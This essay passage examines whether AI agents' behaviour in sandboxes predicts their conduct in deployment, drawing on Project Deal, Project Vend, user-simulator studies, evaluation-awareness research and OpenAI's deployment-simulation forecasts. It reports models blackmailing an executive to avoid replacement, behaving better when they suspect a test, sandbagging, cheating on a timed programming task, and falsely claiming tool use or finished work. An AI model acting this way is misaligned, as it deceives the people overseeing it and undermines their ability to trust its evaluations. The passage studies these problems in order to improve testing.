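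Those figures come from one of four markets that ran in parallel. Employees honoured only the deals from Run A, and Anthropic told them which market was real only after they completed a survey. The planned comparison was between models, although the arrangement resembles an experiment on real stakes. All agents in Runs A and D were Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In Runs B and C, each employee had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents and usually got better prices, but employees rated the deals as equally fair.

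Runs A and D still allow a rough comparison between honoured and unhonoured deals. Anthropic counts 782 deals across all four markets. In a summary of the project's technical appendix, the blogger dgallitelli lists 364 deals by which model bought and which sold, and these counts fit only the two mixed markets. That leaves 418 deals for Runs A and D. About 232 of them were in Run D, a quarter more than the about 186 in Run A, where people honoured the deals.

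The gap between Runs A and D does not show that real stakes make agents trade less. If nothing in their context identified Run A as the real market, the agents could not have responded to its stakes. According to dgallitelli, Run A took place in a public Slack channel and Run D in a private one, which might have affected trading. With only one market of each kind, the gap could also easily be due to chance. It does show that markets with the same model can produce quite different totals, so a study of real stakes would need many markets of each kind.

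The exchange of goods and the gift cards that settled the budgets came too late to affect the agents, but they did affect people. One employee's agent bought him exactly the same snowboard he already owned. If the deals had not been honoured, the purchase would still have counted as a success, but he would not have ended up with a second snowboard.

In Project Vend, by contrast, the agent, Claudius, could face the consequences of a transaction while it was still making decisions. Its instructions included an opening balance and a warning that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Real customers can discover that such an account doesn't exist, but a sandbox would record a sale if a simulated customer simply wrote that it had paid.

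Even this shop was partly simulated. The email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Andon Labs had earlier built Vending-Bench, a full simulation of the business, but the reports on Project Vend do not compare the same agent in both. Anthropic's statement that simulations "only get you so far" is based on experience with unexpected situations in the shop, not on a measured difference.

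Payments look like the easiest item for the defenders because a sandbox can easily update an account balance, but realistic text about payments can depend on real trades. In Project Deal, agents traded in one real market and in three whose deals nobody honoured. Those three depended on the real one, because employees offered their own belongings and named their prices after Anthropic had promised a real exchange. If they had known that every deal was imaginary, they might have listed other things at other prices, which would have changed the instructions the agents read. Part of the cost of realistic text was therefore a real market with a total budget of $6,900.

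### Consequences that arrive after the test

Some consequences appear only after a sandbox has ended. If each unpaid seller who has not yet complained has a 10% chance of doing so on any given day, a two-day sandbox will include 19% of those sellers' complaints and a two-week one will include 77%. The two-day sandbox might therefore suggest that sellers rarely mind going unpaid.

Inverted Passion's experiment ended before some consequences of the agents' actions could occur. Agents were told to earn money or "die" and given a simulated web, mailbox and bitcoin wallet. One agent signed up for small online jobs and invented a name, date of birth and address when a platform asked for its real identity. It submitted five answers for a possible $10 tip, but none had been approved when it reached the 50-turn limit. In deployment, the money might have arrived the next day, or the platform might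 have discovered the false identity and closed the account.

Other delays are much longer. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius and the agent acting as its chief executive were ready to make a contract setting the price in advance for onions to be delivered in January. A staff member then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Any legal trouble could have come months later. To include it in a sandbox, the builder would have needed to know about the law and write a letter from the regulator.

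The defenders have a strong reply to the objection about waiting. A model does nothing between calls, so it does not experience three days of silence. The harness can call it one second after the last message and give it a date three days later, provided that every other clock and document agrees. If only the passage of time is missing, simulating it takes almost no work. Longer simulated periods take more work because the builder has to decide what everyone else did in the meantime.

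Over a long deployment, people can change how they try to manipulate an agent. In the first phase of Project Vend, staff talked Claudius into numerous discounts. By the second phase, they had begun to tire of asking, which Anthropic acknowledges helped the shop's results, and they moved on to other tricks. One persuaded Claudius that an entire part of the organisation had voted to name the chief executive "Big Dawg", and then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. A sandbox whose customers repeated the first month's requests would not have tested Claudius against these later tricks.

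Agents may also be active when nobody is watching. Anthropic's staff sometimes found that Claudius and the agent acting as its chief executive had exchanged messages all night, moving from sales targets to "eternal transcendence". A sandbox that skipped from closing time to the next morning would have missed these conversations. Running the agents through the night would have included them but used many more tokens.

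### Simulated customers and real ones

The hardest text to write in advance is what other people will say, because it depends on what the agent says to them. Builders usually assign this job to another language model. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how well that works on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks about flights and shopping. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, while the same GPT-5.2 agent served everyone. Their figures for one simulator, GPT-4o, show how different the customers' messages can be:

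| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give all the relevant details at once, whereas a person might begin with a first name and a vague request. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Since the agent and the tasks were the same, the 14-point gap must, apart from sampling error, come from what the customers wrote. The distance d between the two sets of trajectories is then at least 0.14 for the simulator with the highest success rate.

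People's judgments of success also differed from the results of the benchmark's automatic check, which compares the final database with the expected one. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. A sandbox for the buying agent could misjudge success in a similar way if it counted only completed transfers. A seller who agreed to wait a week might be satisfied without a transfer, while one who received it only after sending five reminders might not consider the promise kept.

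The people in this study were also role-playing, with no real flight at stake. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) comes closer to deployment by using 2,790 real sales conversations with known purchase outcomes. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real ones. The simulators were least realistic for customers who decided not to buy. A simulated seller with the same tendency would keep discussing an unpaid bill after a real seller had found another buyer.

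*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a growing body of work with similar findings, in which simulated users are more predictable and cooperative than people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too weak on hard ones, and replacing one simulator with another changed success rates by up to 9 points. A firm therefore can't correct for simulated users' politeness by subtracting a fixed amount from an agent's success rate.

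Some simulators object more often than real users do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real conversations in which an assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's belief, then compared the user's actual reply with simulated ones. A language model judged which replies pushed back. Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It mostly objected when the assistant was wrong, even if the assistant had endorsed the user's belief.

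This affects what a sandbox can show about the consequences of an agent's choices. If a buying agent can either dispute an invoice or accept it, and simulated sellers object equally often in both cases, the agent never meets the extra resistance that disputing causes. Matching what makes people object is also a separate task from matching how often they object. Claude Opus 5.5 came closer to the real difference in pushback between challenges and endorsements, but after a challenge it pushed back about twice as often as people did.

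The defenders can answer that a builder should write more realistic customers, but early attempts have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a more human persona for GPT-5-mini. Some features improved, but the model's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale, and its errors in predicting the agent's success grew. They tried this on only 50 tasks and do not conclude that prompting can't work. Huang gave Luna examples of real replies, which brought its overall rate of objection closer to people's but did not make it respond to challenges. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, restored the difference between challenges and endorsements, though this may only mean that the model followed the instruction.

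Putting people in the sandbox is more dependable. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing agents broadly with simulators, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check whether the conclusions hold. This costs far more per conversation, and people paid to play a seller still don't lose $40 when the agent breaks its promise. The Project Vend staff could gain things such as free goods from their tricks, which may be one reason they invented so many.

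None of this applies in the same way when the other party is also an agent, as in the $40 example, because the sandbox can then run the seller's actual model with its actual harness and instructions. Vijjini, Mysore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks*, found that teams of simulated people, all played by GPT-4.1, mostly exchanged suggestions, information and agreement, and rarely disagreed or showed tension. This is a defect in a simulation of human teams, but it may be a fair forecast of how a team of GPT-4.1 agents would behave if a firm deployed one.

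The firm still has to know which agents it will meet. In Project Deal, Opus sellers averaged $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Some of that gap may reflect different goods, but for the same item an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Suppliers may not disclose which model they use, and they can replace it at any time, so the firm would have to test against several. It would also have to simulate the people behind those agents, including how one of them eventually notices that $40 is missing.

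## Does behaviour change when an agent takes the setting to be real?

Recognising a test undermines transfer only if it changes what the agent does, and the two sides first disagree about whether it does. Defenders of the transfer argument expect the agent to behave much the same whether or not it believes the setting is real, while critics expect it to behave differently.

Here, an agent "takes the setting to be real" if it writes that the setting is real, or if its activations resemble those it has on real requests. Neither requires anything like human belief.

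Suppose an agent takes the setting to be a test in a share a<sub>S</sub> of sandbox runs and a share a<sub>D</sub> of deployed runs. If its conduct otherwise depends on nothing that differs between the settings, then

$$P_S(B) - P_D(B) = (a_S - a_D)(b_{\text{test}} - b_{\text{real}})$$

where b is the rate of behaviour B when the agent takes the setting to be a test or real. Say the buying agent suspects a test in 40% of simulated purchases and 5% of real ones, and pays 98% of the time when it does and 88% when it doesn't. The sandbox rate is then 92% and the deployed rate 88.5%, a gap of 3.5 points. Detection scores bear only on the first factor. The second can be positive or negative.

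### Better when watched, worse when nothing is at stake

Levitt and List expected scrutiny to make people more generous in the laboratory. A model could show a similar bias if its training rewarded good conduct in situations that looked like tests. The buying agent would then pay more reliably in the sandbox than in deployment.

The opposite bias is just as easy to imagine. An agent instructed to keep costs down has less reason to pay if it thinks the seller is only a program and nobody will lose $40. The sandbox would then make the agent look worse than it is.

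Experiments have found both patterns. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) gave three open models about 150 harmful requests in two versions, one with real names and one with invented names. For example, a model was asked to forge an academic transcript from Stanford University or from "Test University". QwQ-32B carried out 69.7% of the requests with invented names and 36.2% of those with real ones. The other two models also complied more often when the name was invented. This fits the idea that models are less careful when nothing seems to be at stake, but the result has another possible explanation. Forging a transcript from a university that doesn't exist is less harmful, so a model could treat the two requests differently without suspecting a test in either.

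Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found the reverse association in Qwen3-32B. They took 55 harmful requests that often led the model to mention testing, ran each one 500 times, and sorted the answers by what the model had written in its reasoning:

| What the reasoning mentioned | Share of answers that refused |
|---|---|
| No test | 34.7% |
| A test of the model's abilities | 42.6% |
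| A test of its safety | 79.8% |
| A test of both | 54.1% |
| A test of something unspecified | 77.2% |

The model refused more often whenever it mentioned a test, but the size of the increase varied widely. Part of this variation comes from the requests, since some prompt both more suspicion and more refusals than others. When Zhuang and Aranguri compared answers to the same request, the model still complied 32 points more often if it thought the user was testing its abilities than if it thought the user was testing its safety.

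A single figure for "awareness" can therefore hide two effects that cancel out. Suppose half of the buying agents that suspect a test think it concerns honesty and always pay, while the other half think it concerns saving money and pay 80% of the time. Together they pay 90% of the time. If agents that suspect nothing also pay 90% of the time, recognition appears to have no effect, even though it changed the payment rate in both groups. A firm that made its sandbox look more like a negotiation exercise could then shift the overall payment rate without changing how many agents recognised the test.

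### Blackmail in "real" and "test" runs

The most quoted comparison comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. In its best-known scenario, a model handling email for a fictional company learns that an executive plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. The scenario tests whether the model uses the affair to blackmail him.

In one variant, Lynch and colleagues told Claude Opus 4 to consider in its reasoning whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real and 6.5% of those in which it called the scenario a test. It said the scenario was real in 21.4% of runs, so if it called the rest tests, the overall blackmail rate was about 17%. An agent that always took its setting to be real, and behaved as Claude did when it said so, would blackmail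 more than three times as often.

However, the model's conclusion about whether the setting was real was not randomly assigned. The model wrote it in the same stretch of reasoning that led to its decision, so whatever influenced one may have influenced the other. In some runs, the model may have already decided against blackmail when it added that the scenario looked like a test. Reading the emails closely may also have led it to conclude both that the story was contrived and that blackmail was wrong.

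An invented example shows how far this could go. Suppose three-quarters of the runs reason carefully and the rest hastily:

| Kind of run | Share of all runs | Calls the scenario a test | Blackmails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 75% | 97% | 2% |
| Hasty | 25% | 23% | 61% |

Within each kind of run, careful or hasty, what the model says about the scenario makes no difference to what it does. Yet the blackmail rate is 55% across all runs in which the model calls the scenario real and 6% across those in which it calls the scenario a test, almost exactly as in the experiment. The split between careful and hasty runs has to be very sharp to produce the whole gap, so a split like this more plausibly explains part of it.

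A smaller experiment shows the same problem. Claude Opus 4 had to write a program that sorted a list within a time limit, which was impossibly short in half the runs, and researchers recorded whether it cheated. With dramatic prompts, it mentioned a test in 8 of 24 runs and cheated in 5 of those 8, compared with 5 of the other 16. With toned-down prompts that also asked it to consider whether the setting was real, it called 29 of 36 runs an evaluation and cheated in none of them. It cheated in one of the seven it called real, where it argued that it was correcting a mistaken time limit. The association between calling the setting a test and cheating thus changed direction between versions. There are too few runs to conclude much about cheating, but they do show that the model's stated belief can depend on the prompt, since it almost never called the setting real when the prompt threatened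 it with shutdown or restrictions.

Models also state beliefs about their setting less often when the prompt doesn't ask for them. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most open models almost never mentioned testing when given scenarios like those in *Agentic Misalignment*. Even capable models stopped mentioning it when instructions to reflect on their own situation were removed. If a buying agent's prompt doesn't ask whether its setting is real, the agent may never state a belief to compare.

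Abdelnabi and Salem's data suggest that mentions of a test in a model's reasoning can affect its behaviour much less than the correlation between the two implies. In one set of harmful requests, QwQ-32B carried out 16.4% of the tasks when its reasoning mentioned a test and 38.8% when it treated the task as ordinary. Abdelnabi and Salem suspect that the tasks it treated as ordinary were less harmful. When they raised or lowered the number of such mentions on held-out requests from the same set, the compliance rate did not change significantly. The language model that judged compliance may have missed subtle refusals, so a modest effect remains possible.

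### Telling the model that it is in a test

The simplest way to separate cause from coincidence is to randomise what the model reads about its setting. *Value Leakage* (2026) did something close to this in a study of how far models' own values bias their answers in tasks such as Donation Bet. Adding a prompt sentence that announced a model evaluation "designed to test your behavior" made almost all models mention testing more often and greatly reduced their bias.

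This is good evidence that text about a test can improve conduct, and it was obtained without altering the model. But besides identifying the setting, the sentence tells the model that somebody is examining its behaviour, which may make it more careful for the same reason that an instruction to be careful would.

The firm could run the same experiment with its buying agent. Suppose that adding "This is a simulated purchase" raises the share of runs in which the agent treats the purchase as a test from 20% to 70%, and that the payment rate rises from 90% to 95%. If the sentence affects payment only by changing how the agent takes the setting, the effect of taking it to be a test is

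$$\frac{95 - 90}{0.70 - 0.20} = 10 \text{ percentage points}$$

This condition is hard to meet. If the sentence also reminds the agent of its duties, some of the 10 points come from that reminder rather than from the agent recognising the test. Researchers can reduce this problem by trying several sentences that announce a test without hinting at what the examiner wants.

Nguyen and colleagues tried the reverse, telling a model that it was deployed. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered 58.6% of a set of questions about hazardous knowledge when it tried, and 15.6% when the prompt told it to underperform. Adding a sentence about deployment to the end of the prompt recovered 83% of the lost accuracy, bringing it to about 51%. Text about the setting again had a large effect, but the added sentence may have worked mainly by overriding the instruction to underperform.

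### Inserting the thought into the model's reasoning

Besides adding a sentence to the prompt, researchers can edit the model's own reasoning and let it continue, to see whether a remark about testing affects the answer or merely accompanies it.

Zhuang and Aranguri took reasoning in which Qwen3-32B had not mentioned a test, replaced one sentence with a remark such as "The user is testing me", and generated 50 continuations for each of 52 requests. The remarks differed only in what the user was supposedly testing. The refusal rate differed by 21.9 points between a remark about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse. In their abstract and discussion, they describe fewer refusals after remarks about ability, which matches the table above, but they label the shifts the other way round in part of their results section. The direction of the difference is therefore less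 certain than its size.

They also tried the opposite, cutting off the reasoning just before it mentioned a test and having the model continue from there. In 66% of continuations, the model made the same kind of remark again, often in the next sentence. The request and the earlier reasoning evidently led to the remark, so deleting it did not remove its cause. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) had used this method on a different model, Kimi K2.5, in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, and found that the remark itself did shift compliance.

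A broader experiment found a much smaller effect. Researchers inserted remarks about testing into the reasoning of eight open models, or removed them, on four sets of questions about safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and politics. As a control, they inserted equally reflective remarks that did not mention testing. Inserting a remark about testing about a third of the way through the reasoning had almost no effect on the answers in any of the four sets. In runs where the models brought up testing themselves, the average difference in answers was at most 3.7 points.

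Remarks at the very beginning had more influence. On political questions, they raised the share of noncommittal answers by 11.3 points. This suggests that models often settle on an answer early, before a later mention of testing can change it.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Most of the effect on safety in the eight-model experiment came from Qwen3-32B, the model Zhuang and Aranguri studied, and the other models changed little. Zhuang and Aranguri also selected requests that made the model suspicious, while the released models in the eight-model experiment seldom gave unsafe answers to begin with. If a model already refuses 98% of requests, recognising a test can raise that rate by at most 2 points. The suspicion raised by an ordinary purchase may be closer to that in the eight-model experiment than to that in Zhuang and Aranguri's, but a firm whose agent runs on Qwen3-32B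 would have reason to check whether the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models can tell, better than chance, when somebody has inserted or edited text in what looks like their own past output. This weakens the method, because a model that recognises a remark as inserted has evidence of a test, whatever the remark says. The control remarks in the eight-model experiment partly deal with this problem, because they are inserted too, but they can't show what would have happened if the model had reached the thought unaided.

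### Changing the model from inside

Steering leaves the text alone. Researchers push the model's activations towards or away from "test", as Heidari and colleagues did. Abdelnabi and Salem did this by changing the model's weights. They trained a probe to separate reasoning that mentioned a test from reasoning that did not, found the 800 places in the network that best matched the probe's direction, and strengthened or weakened the direction there. On the transcript-forging requests and others like them, the share of tasks carried out changed as follows:

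| Model and name used in the request | Unchanged | Pushed away from "test" | Pushed towards "test" |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, real | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| QwQ-32B, invented | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, real | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, invented | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B, real | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B, invented | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

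With about 150 tasks per cell, changes of two or three points could easily be due to chance, but most of the changes here are larger. QwQ and Distill-Qwen did more harm when pushed towards "test" and less harm when pushed away from it, though the decrease is less clear for Distill-Qwen. A sandbox that looked like a test would therefore make these models seem more dangerous than they are.

Qwen3's results are harder to interpret. Pushing the model away from "test" doubled its compliance with requests that used real names. Abdelnabi and Salem conclude that recognising a test had been restraining it. If so, pushing it towards "test" should have lowered compliance, but compliance didn't fall. The model may already have been as restrained as recognising a test could make it. The push away from "test" could also be up to five times as strong as the push towards it, so it may have weakened the model's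 refusals directly.

Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, built a model whose deployed behaviour they knew. They trained it to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when it took the setting to be an evaluation. When they steered its activations towards "deployment", it added fewer type hints, even if the prompt contained a cue that it was being tested. Steering can therefore reveal deployed behaviour during a test, at least when the behaviour is a harmless habit that researchers trained into the model. The result doesn't show that ordinary models behave differently when tested, or that steering would reveal the difference if they did.

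Some evidence comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading commercial model. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Anthropic reported steering the model against features that had become more prominent during alignment training. Several of them related to fake or suspicious content. Suppressing some of these features made Sonnet mention testing much less often and misbehave more, as one would expect if recognising tests had made it behave better in them.

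### What else steering changes

Steering meant to hide the test from the model may also change the model in other ways. The direction for "this is a test" may overlap with the direction for "I should refuse", so that steering along one partly steers along the other. The model's behaviour would then change even if its belief about the setting had no influence on what it did.

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) compared each neuron's activity in sentences where a model mentioned a test with its activity elsewhere in the model's reasoning. They picked the neurons that differed most and held each at its usual value from outside such sentences. Without this intervention, between 12.6% and 51.8% of answers mentioned a test, depending on the model and questions. Holding 5,000 neurons reduced the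 share to at most 1.4%, while holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

In QwQ-32B, the intervention also reduced refusals of harmful requests. Feng and colleagues looked at questions where the model mentioned no test with or without the intervention, so the intervention had not removed any remark about testing. When they intervened on 30,000 neurons, refusals on these questions still fell from 56.5% to 46.4%. Intervening on random neurons gave a refusal rate of 54.5%.

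To find out why, they repeated the intervention but restored whatever the chosen neurons normally contribute along the refusal direction. Refusals partly recovered, while mentions of testing stayed rare. Comparing the versions let them divide the total drop in refusals into parts:

| Possible reason for the drop | Share of the drop |
|---|---|
| The remark about testing is missing from the reasoning | 4–10% |
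| Unmentioned recognition is weaker, or something else inside the model changed | 39–47% |
| The neurons contribute less to refusal directly | 48–57% |

The figures vary with the number of neurons. The share for the missing remark is within its margin of error of zero, and the share for unmentioned recognition is an upper limit. If the same division held in another steering experiment where refusals fell by 10 points, recognition of the test could account for at most about 5 of those points.

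Feng and colleagues made this division only for QwQ-32B, so we can't assume it holds for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But it is a reason not to treat the whole rise in Sonnet's misbehaviour as the difference between its behaviour in tests and in deployment. It also shows that one effect can occur largely without the other. On one set of tasks, holding only 1,000 neurons made mentions of testing much rarer, while refusals stayed close to their usual level.

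Other experiments give more reasons for caution. When Nguyen and colleagues steered the underperforming Llama model with their probe, it recovered less than 5% of its lost accuracy. Steering with features that seemed relevant to testing or deception recovered up to 25%, but steering with a feature for Japanese emoticons and cute expressions recovered almost 22%. Without that comparison, the 25% would have looked like evidence that the model was underperforming because it recognised a test. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering could break a model, and Qwen3-32B sometimes returned empty answers. A careless count could record an empty answer as an improvement because it contains no blackmail.

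Steering can also change which kind of test the model suspects. Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen3-32B towards "test" with a direction made by Hua and colleagues. Among the answers that mentioned a test, the share that mentioned only a safety test fell from 43.9% to 19.4%, while the share that mentioned only an ability test doubled to 57%. The model complied more often when it suspected an ability test, so it could recognise tests more often and yet be less cautious. A similar shift may explain why QwQ and Distill-Qwen did more harm when steered towards "test", though Abdelnabi and Salem did not separate the two kinds of test.

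### Changes in conduct that leave no remark

Most of these studies depend at some point on what a model writes about being tested. If it recognises a test without mentioning it, researchers will put the run in the wrong group, which usually makes the difference between the groups look smaller than it is. So even if inserting or removing such remarks changes behaviour only slightly, recognition that the model doesn't write down could still have a larger effect.

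*Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review of the subject, describes Anthropic's Mythos model as behaving in ways typical of a model that recognises a test, with no trace of that recognition in its written reasoning. It is unclear how common this is. In later experiments with the type-hint models that Hua and colleagues had trained, almost all the extra type hints came with an explicit remark about evaluation. When the prompt told the models to answer immediately, they still used more type hints in tests but had no written reasoning in which to mention why. A buying agent that runs without written reasoning to save tokens would be in the same position.

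To study such cases, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trained a model to print a marker whenever it judged a prompt to be part of an evaluation, and not to mention that judgement in any other way. Researchers can check their detection methods against the marker. However, the model prints it mainly in response to cues typical of exam questions, and a model trained to signal its judgement may work differently from one without that training.

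Even a good detector of test prompts may not explain a model's behaviour. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separates test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of about 0.81, but did not find that this direction also revealed the deliberate underperformance it was meant to explain.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that agents in misconfigured tests had reached real systems, where some of their actions had effects. The usual worry about sandboxes is the reverse, that the surroundings are fake and the agent may or may not notice.

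If the agent in such an incident took the systems it reached for part of the exercise, then it mistook real-world text for sandbox text, at least for a while. That supports the defenders, since it means that an agent can't always tell the two apart. But it also helps the critics, because the agent may have gone ahead only because it thought nobody could be hurt. Its conduct would then be weak evidence of what it does when it knows that real people are affected.

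If an agent recognised that a system was real and carried on, that recognition evidently did not restrain it, and its behaviour in the test is a fair guide to what it might do elsewhere. If it stopped instead, the recognition did change its behaviour, and a fully simulated version of the test would have made it look more dangerous than it was. An agent's written reasoning can help to tell these cases apart, with the same reservations as for the blackmail runs.

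These incidents are natural experiments only in a loose sense. Nobody randomly assigned agents to real systems, and a model that carries out its task may be following instructions rather than deciding that harm is acceptable. But the incidents show, as the steering studies cannot, that conduct an agent has practised or been told to show in a sandbox can have real effects once the boundary fails, whether or not the agent knows the setting is real.

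For the buying agent, the equivalent mistake would be a sandbox connected to the firm's real bank account. An agent that treated purchases as practice might place orders freely and pay nobody. The sellers would go unpaid, just as if the agent had set out to cheat them, but the remedy would be different. The firm would have to correct the connection before asking whether the agent can be trusted with real purchases.

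### Evidence about cooperation

These experiments measured blackmail, cheating on a programming task, compliance with harmful requests, deliberate underperformance, biased answers and a habit of writing type hints. None measured whether an agent keeps a promise or shares a resource. Blackmail comes closest, because the model gains something at another party's expense, but the executive and the model have no agreement to keep. The reported outcome of Donation Bet is bias in the model's answers, not generosity, despite the name.

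The refusal studies are a particularly uncertain guide. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many published safety tests consist of such requests, so a model has had many chances to associate testing with refusal. The overlap that Feng and colleagues found between neurons for testing and for refusal may be specific to harmful requests. It is an open question whether anything similar links testing with paying a supplier.

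Cooperation games could produce their own bias. A model that recognises GovSim's fishery as a standard experiment may take fewer fish because the experimenter hopes to see restraint. It may equally treat the simulated fish as worthless and follow its instruction to earn as much as possible. In the Energy Society, no agent donated under the selfish goal, so recognition could not have reduced donations further. Under the shared goal, recognition could have raised or lowered donations.

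The firm can test this by running the same purchase with three prompts assigned at random. One describes the purchase as a simulation, one describes the seller as a real business that is waiting for its money, and one mentions neither. To detect a drop in the payment rate from 95% to 90% reliably, the firm needs about 430 runs for each prompt. Genuine instructions rarely insist that a supplier exists, so an agent may take the sentence about a real business as a sign of a test. A delivery address and an invoice number would suggest a real seller less conspicuously. If the payment rates for all three prompts are within a few percentage points of each other, the firm has some reason to think that recognising a test matters little for this agent and this kind of promise. If the agent pays noticeably less often when it reads that the seller is real, the rate from the ordinary sandbox is probably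 higher than the rate in deployment.

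## Can a sandbox be made close enough to deployment?

The two sides also disagree about whether anyone can build a sandbox whose text matches deployment closely enough, and show that it does. Defenders of the transfer argument see this as an engineering problem. Critics expect too many differences to remain, including some that nobody has thought to measure.

### Replaying real conversations

Most sandbox builders write text that resembles deployment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the text from deployment itself. Their method, which they developed at OpenAI and call deployment simulation, forecasts how often a new model will misbehave once the company releases it:

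1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Write a fixed grading prompt for each kind and count how often it occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After the release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model and compare.

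Testing a new model on a context copied from an older model's deployment comes close to satisfying the third premise of the transfer argument for a single reply. Mismatches can remain because people may write different things to the new model than they wrote to the old one, and the test setup may differ from the system that runs the model for real users.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They used GPT-5 to grade them for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tools. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding agent, so the results describe ordinary chat. The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but reconstructed those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards.

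### How accurate the forecasts were

The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would therefore be about 7 or 15.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every release. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome, but using GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast gives about 0.87. On the scoring rule the team chose in advance, the simulation beat last period's rates for 11 of the 20 behaviours but did slightly worse on average, so there is no evidence of an overall gain (p = 0.66).

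Forecasts are most useful when something is about to change, and the simulation predicted changes better than OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on 13 cases in which the real rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where those prompts had produced no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7. When small changes are counted as well, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 and the difficult prompts in 16.

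A few of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how uneven the results were:

| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished work when it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
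| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation almost exactly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools. It was much less accurate about calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and pretends to have run a search. It predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

### Where the largest errors came from

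To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply again to openings from its own deployment conversations and compared the new replies with the originals. The model and the openings were the same, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the test environment. They then compared these simulated replies with GPT-5.4's simulated replies to openings from GPT-5.2's conversations, which isolates the effect of changes in what people write.

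The test environment accounted for the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Last season's conversations turned out to be a good substitute for this season's, which supports the defenders. But the calculator-hacking forecast failed for a behaviour that involves a tool, as critics would expect. Williams and colleagues suspect, however, that the main cause was that their test drew replies from the model through different software from the one that serves ChatGPT users. They have since corrected this, and another round of forecasts would show whether that was enough.

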